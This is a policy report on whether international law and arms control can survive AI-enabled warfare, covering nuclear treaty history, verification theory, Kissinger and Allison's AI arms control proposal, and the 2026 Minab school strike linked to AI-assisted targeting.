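# Can the rules-based international order survive AI-enabled warfare, and what would AI arms control require?

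## The rules-based order, arms control and the offence-defence balance

The rules-based international order is the body of treaties, customary law, institutions and shared expectations by which states limit and justify what they do to one another, including their use of force. Most of it dates from after 1945, when the victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations. Arms control developed within that order from about 1960. It consists of agreed or tacit limits between potential enemies on making, holding, deploying or using weapons. According to the peace researcher Hugh Miall, the effort to manage arms competition was a key element of the order for almost fifty years, until about 2010.

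Artificial intelligence (AI) reached the battlefield while the rules-based order and arms control were both weakening. Armed forces now use it to pick out targets, guide drones and find flaws in an enemy's software. This report asks whether the existing rules can still bind states that fight in this way, and what arms control for AI would have to contain. The answers depend on older ideas about law, weapons, and why states that want peace still arm against each other.

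### The rules on force

International law is narrower than the rules-based order. It consists of rules that legally bind states, mostly because they joined a treaty or because long practice has become custom. The order also includes institutions, political promises and habits that no court could enforce. Lodgaard (2020) writes in *Arms Control and World Order* that such an order can rest on coercion by a dominant power, on interests that happen to converge, or on agreed norms.

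In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states promised to respect one another's borders, but they deliberately did not make it a treaty. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it broke both that promise and the UN Charter, which is law. Russia and China say that they defend international law with the UN at its centre, and they regard "rules-based order" as a Western phrase for rules they did not write. The distinction between political promises and law matters for AI because most of what states have so far agreed about its military use is not legally binding.

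Five legal rules matter most here. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids a state to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. Iraq broke this rule when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, after an armed attack, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Kuwait could therefore lawfully fight back and ask others to help.

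The remaining three belong to international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, which applies once fighting has begun, whoever started it. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so a pilot may bomb a barracks but not a block of flats occupied only by civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Flattening a full apartment building to kill one sniper on its roof would break this rule. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, such as checking recent imagery before striking a building that an old file lists as a depot.

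The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution set no numerical limits. Whether civilian harm is "excessive" is a matter of judgement, and which precautions are feasible depends on the tools available, so a commander with better software arguably has to do more checking. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, holds that the laws of war require human judgement whatever the weapon. States still disagree on how much human control this means.

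### Three kinds of weapon, and why they are hard to count

"Military AI" covers tools that raise different legal problems. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, which a human then approves or rejects. One example is the American Project Maven, which speeds up the search of drone video for possible targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Ships have carried guns that can do this against incoming missiles for decades. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that states have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. A cyber weapon is code that exploits a flaw in a computer system to disrupt, damage or control it. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and no government has officially admitted to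 writing it.

In practice the categories overlap. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is formally using decision support, but may exercise little more judgement than someone who switches on an autonomous weapon. AI can also find the flaws that a cyber weapon exploits.

Gardels's review *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* summarises the strategic problem that the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher describe in *The Age of AI* (2021). Cold War planners could locate and count troops, ships, missile silos and warheads. But networks with both civilian and military uses can launch attacks from addresses that nobody can trace or that a government can disown, so rivals cannot tell how far ahead or behind they are, or how much of a lead would be enough. "At what point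 does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" they ask. Because each side must guess, each has a reason to keep building.

Secrecy makes this worse. Unlike a nuclear missile, a cyber weapon usually stops working once its owner has declared it, because the target can repair the flaw it exploits. A Hoover Institution essay on Kissinger's late work concludes that states therefore have a standing incentive to hide what they have. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also expected AI to make sophisticated cyber operations cheaper and to complicate both the control of escalation and attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack.

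Autonomy poses a different difficulty. Gill argues in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* that lethal autonomy is less a class of countable objects than a property that spreads through existing weapons. An inspector can count drones but cannot see from the outside whether a drone waits for a human command, and a software update could change that overnight. The claim that AI weapons are invisible is therefore stronger for code than for the hardware that carries it, which satellites can photograph and customs officers can stop.

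### What arms control is for

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote the standard account of arms control, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They started from the premise that enemies have military interests in common, and drew from it three aims that Michael Krepon, in a note for the Stimson Center, calls canonical: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to cut the costs and risks of competing in arms, and to limit the violence if war comes. A hotline between capitals serves the first aim, a cap on an expensive class of weapon serves the second, and a ban on poison gas serves the third.

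Arms control is distinct from disarmament. In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling treats it as an extension of military strategy toward collaboration with potential enemies, and concedes that the level of armament need not fall. A confidence-building measure, such as advance notice of a large exercise, makes misunderstanding less likely without removing any weapons.

Much of the early theory dealt with crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Suppose that two states both prefer peace, but each could cripple the other with a surprise attack. In a crisis, each has a reason to strike first because the other may attack out of fear of being attacked. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that each state then sees being attacked, rather than peace, as the alternative to attacking. The remedy is to make forces hard to destroy, so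 that a government can risk waiting.

This account faces two serious objections. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1976 that war between the superpowers was already extremely unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds. He thought its most attainable aim was saving money. His argument carries less weight for AI, since states are already using these weapons in wars. Jervis raised the deeper objection that the theory fits wars that start from mutual fear, as many people read 1914, but not wars that start because a state wants conquest, as in 1939. Reassurance may be the wrong response to a determined aggressor. Even so, Jervis pointed out that the enemies of the Second World War refrained from using gas against each other on the battlefield, so intense hostility does not rule out every limit.

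Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, had long held that political conflict causes wars, but that certain kinds or deployments of weapons make the decision to fight more likely (quoted in Krepon 2012). In his 1976 essay "Arms Control and World Order", Bull argued that agreements between the two superpowers reduced the danger of war but also preserved the superpowers' privileged position, and that states outside the agreements had no obvious reason to accept this as just. He concluded that arms control needed some idea of a world order that other states could regard as legitimate.

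Bull made a similar argument in a 1974 address, which O'Neill recounts in *Remembering Hedley*. Bull said it was not credible that a handful of states would keep a permanent monopoly on the most destructive weapons. The same difficulty faces any plan for the United States and China to restrain AI in other countries while keeping their own lead.

Arms control agreements differ in form as well as purpose. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, separates legally binding agreements from informal ones such as political commitments, codes of behaviour and export controls. Treaties can provide for inspections and dispute settlement, which helps with verification (checking that the other parties comply), but they are slow to negotiate and hard to amend. Informal measures are quicker and more flexible, but easier to abandon. Péczeli expects that AI and cyber capabilities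 will mostly be hard to regulate through formal treaties, because they are dual-use and hard to verify, and there is too little political support.

### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

States that want only to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic explanation, which is that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open. Any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off trade, so it threatened other maritime states whatever Britain intended.

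Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This balance includes both the relative cost of attack and defence and the advantage of striking first. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis can turn into a war within days, even when arsenals are modest. The second variable is whether forces for attack look different from forces for defence. Where they do, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions.

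Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states must behave like aggressors. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it. | Arming still worries neighbours, but moderate forces are enough. Example: fortresses backed by armies and mobile guns, the pattern of most periods in history. |
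| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | States can signal peaceful intent, yet aggression may pay. Example (hypothetical): both sides rely on missile submarines, and both can hunt them down. | The safest case. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find. |

Nobody can reliably block a nuclear attack, but a state whose missiles would survive one can always retaliate, so attacking makes no sense. Jervis treated this ability to retaliate as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. That is also why submarines rank so well in the table. Their missiles are good for retaliation but, with the accuracy of the 1970s, were poor at destroying an enemy's missiles in their silos.

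Governments act on the offence-defence balance they believe in, and they can be wrong about it for years, as 1914 shows. Europe's leaders believed that attacking would win a war quickly, so they built up their forces, mobilised early and feared to wait. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood their own technology, Europe would have belonged in his safest category.

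Telling offensive from defensive arms is no easier. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops. Still, states have sometimes built the distinction into a treaty. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, while the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its home waters but could not easily cross the ocean to attack.

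AI does badly on this second variable because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. Gill gives the example of a drone swarm, which could shield a group of warships or help break through an opponent's coastal defences. Software that finds flaws helps both programmers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. Jervis also thought that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and many cyber weapons depend on it.

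It is not yet known whether AI will favour attack or defence, the first variable. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gathered arguments for a bias in each direction and asked how growing AI capability might strengthen or weaken them. Most military AI belongs in the upper row of the table, but nobody can yet say with confidence in which column. The answer may also differ between trench warfare and cyber operations. Until it is clearer, the danger is that governments will assume, as they did in 1914, that whoever strikes first will win.

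### The order in 2026, and how to tell whether it survives

The order was in trouble before AI played much part in war. Lodgaard's list of blows to it, drawn up by 2020, includes the annexation of Crimea, China's rejection of a ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, the American withdrawal in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the big powers, and the collapse of one arms control treaty after another. Governments made all of those choices for ordinary political reasons.

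Leaders have since become blunter about the state of the rules-based order. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, described a rupture in the world order, not a transition. He said the strongest had always exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, and that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. A month later the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in a joint strike. According to Pearson, the strike reportedly drew on real-time analysis of his location. Data analysis may have helped to find him, but the decision to kill another state's leader was political and should not be blamed on the technology.

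Any test of whether an international order has ended is a matter of judgement, because no court rules on the question. A practical test can look for three signs that the order still functions.

The first is that states still justify themselves by the rules. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by claiming an exception. Such claims are often hypocritical, but critics can hold the state to them. It is worse when a state offers no legal justification at all. Lodgaard notes that the United States left the Iran deal without mentioning international law.

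Next, others must be able to establish that a breach occurred and who committed it, even if the violator goes unpunished. China ignored the South China Sea ruling, but the tribunal's decision and China's defiance of it are public knowledge. This is the sign that AI affects most directly, because nobody may be held responsible for an attack by untraceable code, or for a strike whose planners cannot reconstruct why the software chose the target, even though the rule still exists.

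The last sign that the order is surviving would be that states can still make new rules, and the evidence on military AI is mixed. The UN General Assembly has adopted a non-binding resolution on military AI's implications for peace and security. In February 2026, the United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding declaration at an international summit in Spain on responsible military AI.

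## US-Soviet nuclear arms control as the model for AI

Between 1963 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated a series of agreements on nuclear arms, and many writers who hope for limits on AI start from that history. The best-known attempt to apply it is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. They accept that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them, but consider the nuclear record the best guidance available. How useful that record is for AI depends on why the two rivals were able to agree.

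### Why the rivals could agree

The United States and the Soviet Union at first failed to agree on nuclear arms control. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own all atomic weapons and no state could build its own. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union had a bomb. Both governments then spent two decades trying to gain a nuclear advantage. At their peak, the two arsenals together held more than 60,000 weapons.

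A stalemate changed their minds. Each side spread its second-strike forces, the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate, across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who learned to destroy one kind would still face the others. By 1962, Kissinger and Allison write, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Once neither government could protect its own cities, a larger arsenal no longer made either side safer. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction.

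Mutual vulnerability means that defences can be dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side also has interceptors that can stop 100. The interceptors make little difference against an attack by all 1,000. But if the side that has them strikes first and destroys 900 enemy missiles on the ground, it can stop all 100 that remain. Knowing this, the rival will either build more missiles or, in a crisis, feel pressure to fire before it loses them.

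In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. Each could defend two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one, and neither could deploy defences that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished one in North Dakota to protect missile silos, then mothballed it in 1975 as too expensive. According to the reference article *SALT Treaties*, both sides doubted that the available defences were worth their cost, which made the agreement easier to reach. That weakens the comparison with AI, which armed forces are adopting because they think it works.

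The two sides did not need to share a philosophy either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) uses the ABM Treaty to show that President Richard Nixon's administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage in the same negotiation. An official who wanted only one of the three could still support the result.

### What the treaties counted

Each side also had to be able to check what the other was doing. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to spy satellites, which had improved greatly by then. Missile silos are large, fixed structures, so a government with good satellites could count its rival's silos without on-site inspections. The superpowers had already agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and in 1972 they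 put that promise in writing.

The 1972 limits on offensive missiles were part of SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Article I of the Interim Agreement, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Treaty Archive lists the American limits as 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet limits as 1,618 and 740. A protocol allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950 if they retired older launchers in exchange. The agreement was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent one.

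The totals look lopsided because they leave out warheads. During the talks the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The United States had not added to its missiles since 1967 but was fitting them with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Satellites could detect silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Competition moved from launchers to warheads. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders can easily observe would encourage the same kind of shift.

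Later treaties went further, but they required inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of small, land-based mobile missiles that could be moved at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. It later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have had free access to American weapons factories. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspectors at a single production facility and a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide incompetence. Coe and Vaynman point out that the new scheme would have missed some violations, but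 both sides accepted it.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited the warheads on deployed missiles. From 2018, it capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not in service. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base at short notice, pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Another eight inspections a year covered sites for weapons not in service.

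Some of the counting was done by convention. Negotiators counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though it can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons. Neither side normally kept any on board, so inspectors would have found none to count. Nuclear weapons were easier to count than software is, but negotiators still had to invent workable units.

### New START's expiry

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding agreement has replaced it. Russia had already suspended its participation in February 2023, eight months before Kissinger and Allison held up nuclear arms control as an example for AI. In September 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. After the treaty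 expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated", as DW reported, and asked for a better one.

Informal restraint may have survived for a time. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. News reports also described talks in Abu Dhabi about a six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. Satellites can still check part of such a promise, since launchers are visible from space, but checking the warhead limit requires inspectors. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do so faster.

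The next opening came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A day later his deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting formal talks, whether with Washington alone or with China as well, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. The campaigner Daryl Kimball confirms in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More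 False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations are under way in any format. The two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

China has long refused to discuss nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat that condition, which is mildly encouraging.

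The treaty lapsed because the governments lost interest in it, although checking compliance was still possible. Survivable forces and good satellites had made agreement possible in 1972, and submarines could still survive an attack and satellites still worked when the treaty lapsed. American officials objected that it ignored Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and left China out, and Russia had stopped carrying it out during the war in Ukraine. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it.

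### Why inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals run expensive arms races when they could often reach the same balance of power by agreement. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

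An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its gates, guards and radars are. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would gain more by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping to the agreement. If catching cheating requires revealing that much, no agreement is possible, even if both governments want one.

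Iraq, their starkest case, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear the inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

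The years between the world wars offer a closer parallel to AI. The great powers managed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards visible to spies, but failed to limit military aircraft. American officials ruled out direct limits on aircraft because no one could establish where the civilian industry ended and military use began. Inspections might have settled this, but Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how run-down its defences were. Coe and Vaynman expect that warships today would likewise be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact. They also mention the drastic option of restricting the civilian technology too, so that inspectors no longer have to tell civilian from military use, but for AI, as for motor vehicles in the 1920s, that could cost more than the arms race.

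The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how often secrecy prevented a deal. The theory also leaves out much of politics. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that upheavals at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between enemies possible.

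### How much checking is enough

A simplified calculation shows why some weapons need closer inspection than others. Suppose a state gains g if it cheats without being caught and loses L if it is caught, and the probability of detection is p. Its average gain from cheating is then (1 − p) × g − p × L, so it can expect to lose by cheating when p is greater than g / (g + L).

With illustrative values of 2 for g and 8 for L, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2. This might describe a state that could secretly add a few missiles to an arsenal of a thousand, where the extra missiles would hardly matter and discovery would provoke a damaging response. If g is instead 8 and L is 2, the threshold is 0.8, which fits a hidden capability that could decide a war before anyone had time to react.

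A simple example shows how much a state must reveal to meet each threshold. Suppose the state has hidden one violation in one of 100 possible places, and an inspector who looks in the right place always recognises it. Checking 21 places at random gives a detection probability of 0.21, just above the lower threshold, and checking 81 is just enough to meet the higher one.

| | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.8 |
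|---|---|---|
| **100 possible silo sites, seen from orbit** | The satellite photographs 21 sites. The state reveals nothing it was not already showing. | The satellite photographs 81 sites, again at no cost in secrets. |
| **100 programs for military drones, checked by reading the code** | Inspectors read 21 programs and learn how those drones recognise targets, and so how to deceive them. | Inspectors read 81 programs. The state has opened most of its drone force to an enemy. |

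The threshold hardly matters for silos, since a satellite can photograph all 100 sites, but it matters a great deal for software. The table also makes software inspection look easier than it would be. Military programs often share code, so an inspector who reads the first few may learn most of what the others contain. An update could also restore a banned function an hour after the inspectors left. Repeated visits would help detect such changes, but they would expose still more code.

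One of two ways to make the problem smaller is to lower the threshold by reducing g or raising L. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ceiling of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden bomb matters less to a state that already has a hundred. By the same reasoning, a total ban on some military use of AI would need closer inspection than a limit on its scale. L depends on whether governments punish cheating. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, holds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that is right, L may be much smaller than it appears. With g at 2, reducing L from 8 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.67.

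The other way is to design checks that establish one fact and reveal little else, as the INF sensor and the covers over New START warheads did. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who would report only whether a state was complying, although the Iraqi case shows why a state might not trust one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to count the chips that train and run it without inspecting the software. Inspectors would then learn more about how much AI a state could build than about what its weapons do.

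### Kissinger and Allison's case

In an October 2023 article, a month before President Joe Biden and Xi were due to meet at a summit in San Francisco, Kissinger and Allison argued that the two leaders should use the summit to talk privately about AI arms control. Each would explain which dangers worried him, what his government was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI would follow, and eventually an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

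Kissinger and Allison rejected more sweeping proposals, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control it. They argued that similar proposals had failed in the nuclear age because they asked leading states to give up sovereignty. No great power, they wrote, had ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

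Their positive argument rests on interests that rivals share. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other states, and each was safer if the other kept its weapons under tight control. In a follow-up essay, Allison gives the example of electronic locks that prevented anyone from using a weapon without the president's authorisation. When American engineers developed them, the United States had an interest in the Soviet Union having similar locks. A government today might likewise want its rival to know how to keep a dangerous AI model away from terrorists.

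The main weakness of this model is its inference that shared interests can lead to limits on AI. The superpowers capped their missiles after both concluded that they could not escape mutual vulnerability. Neither Washington nor Beijing has reached that conclusion about AI. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison describes American security officials as virtually unanimous that their country must stay ahead, and he expects Xi to want the same for China. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the missile submarine, which made a nuclear lead pointless. Kissinger and Allison can answer that the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere while both were still seeking superiority. That precedent supports narrow agreements on shared dangers, but it less strongly supports limits on the competition itself. American-Chinese understandings since 2024 have been narrow.

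### The three differences, three years on

Kissinger and Allison conceded that private firms, rather than governments, were driving AI. In 2024 Allison added that companies made the key choices about which models to train and which risks to accept, and that nationalising them was "sheer fantasy" in the United States. Firms still build the leading models in 2026, but governments have become much keener customers. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes companies and states as being in the same race, with the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces all trying to bring AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. A treaty would therefore have to bind companies through governments that now want the companies' products.

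Private ownership could, however, make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state risks little by opening civilian plants that play no part in its security. They say this is why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. By the same reasoning, a state could open a commercial data centre to inspectors as long as the centre held no military secrets. Fewer centres will meet that condition if armed forces work more closely with AI companies.

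The second difference was that AI is digital. Kissinger and Allison described it as essentially conceptual and its deployment as difficult to observe. Software is no easier to inspect from outside now than it was in 2023. Kimball reports growing international agreement that machines must not replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but no shared definitions and no way to enforce the principle. If a government promises that a human will decide, its rivals cannot check how much judgement that human exercises.

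Events have most clearly borne out the third concession, about speed. Kissinger and Allison thought AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations, and cited experts who expected machines to start setting their own objectives within about five years. In July 2026, according to Kimball, leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research, while diplomacy was failing to keep pace. By comparison, the INF talks on nuclear weapons lasted, with a break, from 1980 to 1987, and New START gave the two sides seven years to meet its limits. If the United States and China had agreed to limits on AI in October 2023 with the same seven-year deadline, they would have had until 2030 to meet them. Rules about conduct, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, should stay useful longer than limits on particular models, because they do not depend on what the best model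 can do.

All three differences rest on a premise that Kissinger and Allison did not question, that there were "just two AI superpowers". They meant that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. A year later Allison still called China the only other AI superpower. The premise is a reasonable description of who can build the most advanced AI, but a poor description of who uses AI in war. Russia and Ukraine both do, and a state can use a model in war without being able to train one.

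The United States no longer accepts a two-power approach even to nuclear arms control. The day after New START expired, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. China, which has more than 600 warheads, answered that the countries with far larger arsenals should cut first. Smaller AI powers could make the same argument to the United States and China.

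The United States and the Soviet Union could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because enriching uranium takes large plants and scarce skills. Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have pledged not to build such weapons. By contrast, anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it in minutes. The United States and China could agree on how they use such models, but to keep the models out of other people's wars, they would need the cooperation of many other states and of the companies that publish models.

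## The Minab school strike: AI-assisted targeting and the laws of war

The laws of war already apply to any strike, whatever software helped to plan it. Their hardest test so far in a war fought with AI is the destruction of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. American forces were using an AI system to help find targets, and a human apparently approved the strike. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into what went wrong.

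### The strike and the dead

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Its building had once belonged to the base, but a wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), lists other visible changes, including three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls.

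Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, collected accounts from survivors and families. Most accounts put the first strike between 11:16 and 11:20 a.m. The school had just learned that the war had begun and was phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. One family got the call at 11:08, and the father reached the school as the missile struck. A teacher in the yard said a second missile hit less than a minute later. Other witnesses and Iran's education ministry counted three strikes.

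Reports of the death toll range from about 150 to 175. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and Iranian state media gave 168. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Its count is the most reliable, because it looks for sources independent of the Iranian government before it adds a name to its minimum count. Boys had classes on the ground floor of what many early reports called a girls' school, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

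There is strong evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk, an American-made cruise missile. Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars using public images, located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base that day, with smoke already rising near the school. ProPublica reported that Iranian media later showed Tomahawk fragments at the site. The United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles.

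### What the American government has said

On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, standing next to him, said only that the matter was under investigation. Four days later, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited an American official who said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun.

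Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, came closest to a public admission when he conceded that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) dates his statement to 19 May. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final official account.

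Publication of the inquiry seems to have lagged behind the work itself. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then kept it, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which is based on unnamed sources. The sources also said that the Pentagon had never ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a target. Another official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. When asked whether he would release the findings, Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". He also suggested, again without evidence, that pictures of the missile fragments might be AI-generated.

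Outsiders have established who fired the missiles and whom they killed, but almost everything known about the decisions inside the American command comes from anonymous officials.

### How Maven produces a target

The AI system in question is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, which Google left in 2018 after protests over its part in military targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes two main components. The first is a set of computer vision models that developers train on large amounts of drone and satellite footage to pick out vehicles, people and other objects. The second is a single display that combines these detections with radar, satellite images and written intelligence, so analysts can follow what happens around a site and choose targets faster.

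In the Iran war, the system also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Several people are supposed to check a suggested target before anyone fires. Under American doctrine, as Just Security describes it, targeting officers must first confirm that the object is a lawful target, using current data from every available intelligence source. A military lawyer reviews the case, and a commander decides whether to strike. Planners assign a weapon and a time only after the commander approves.

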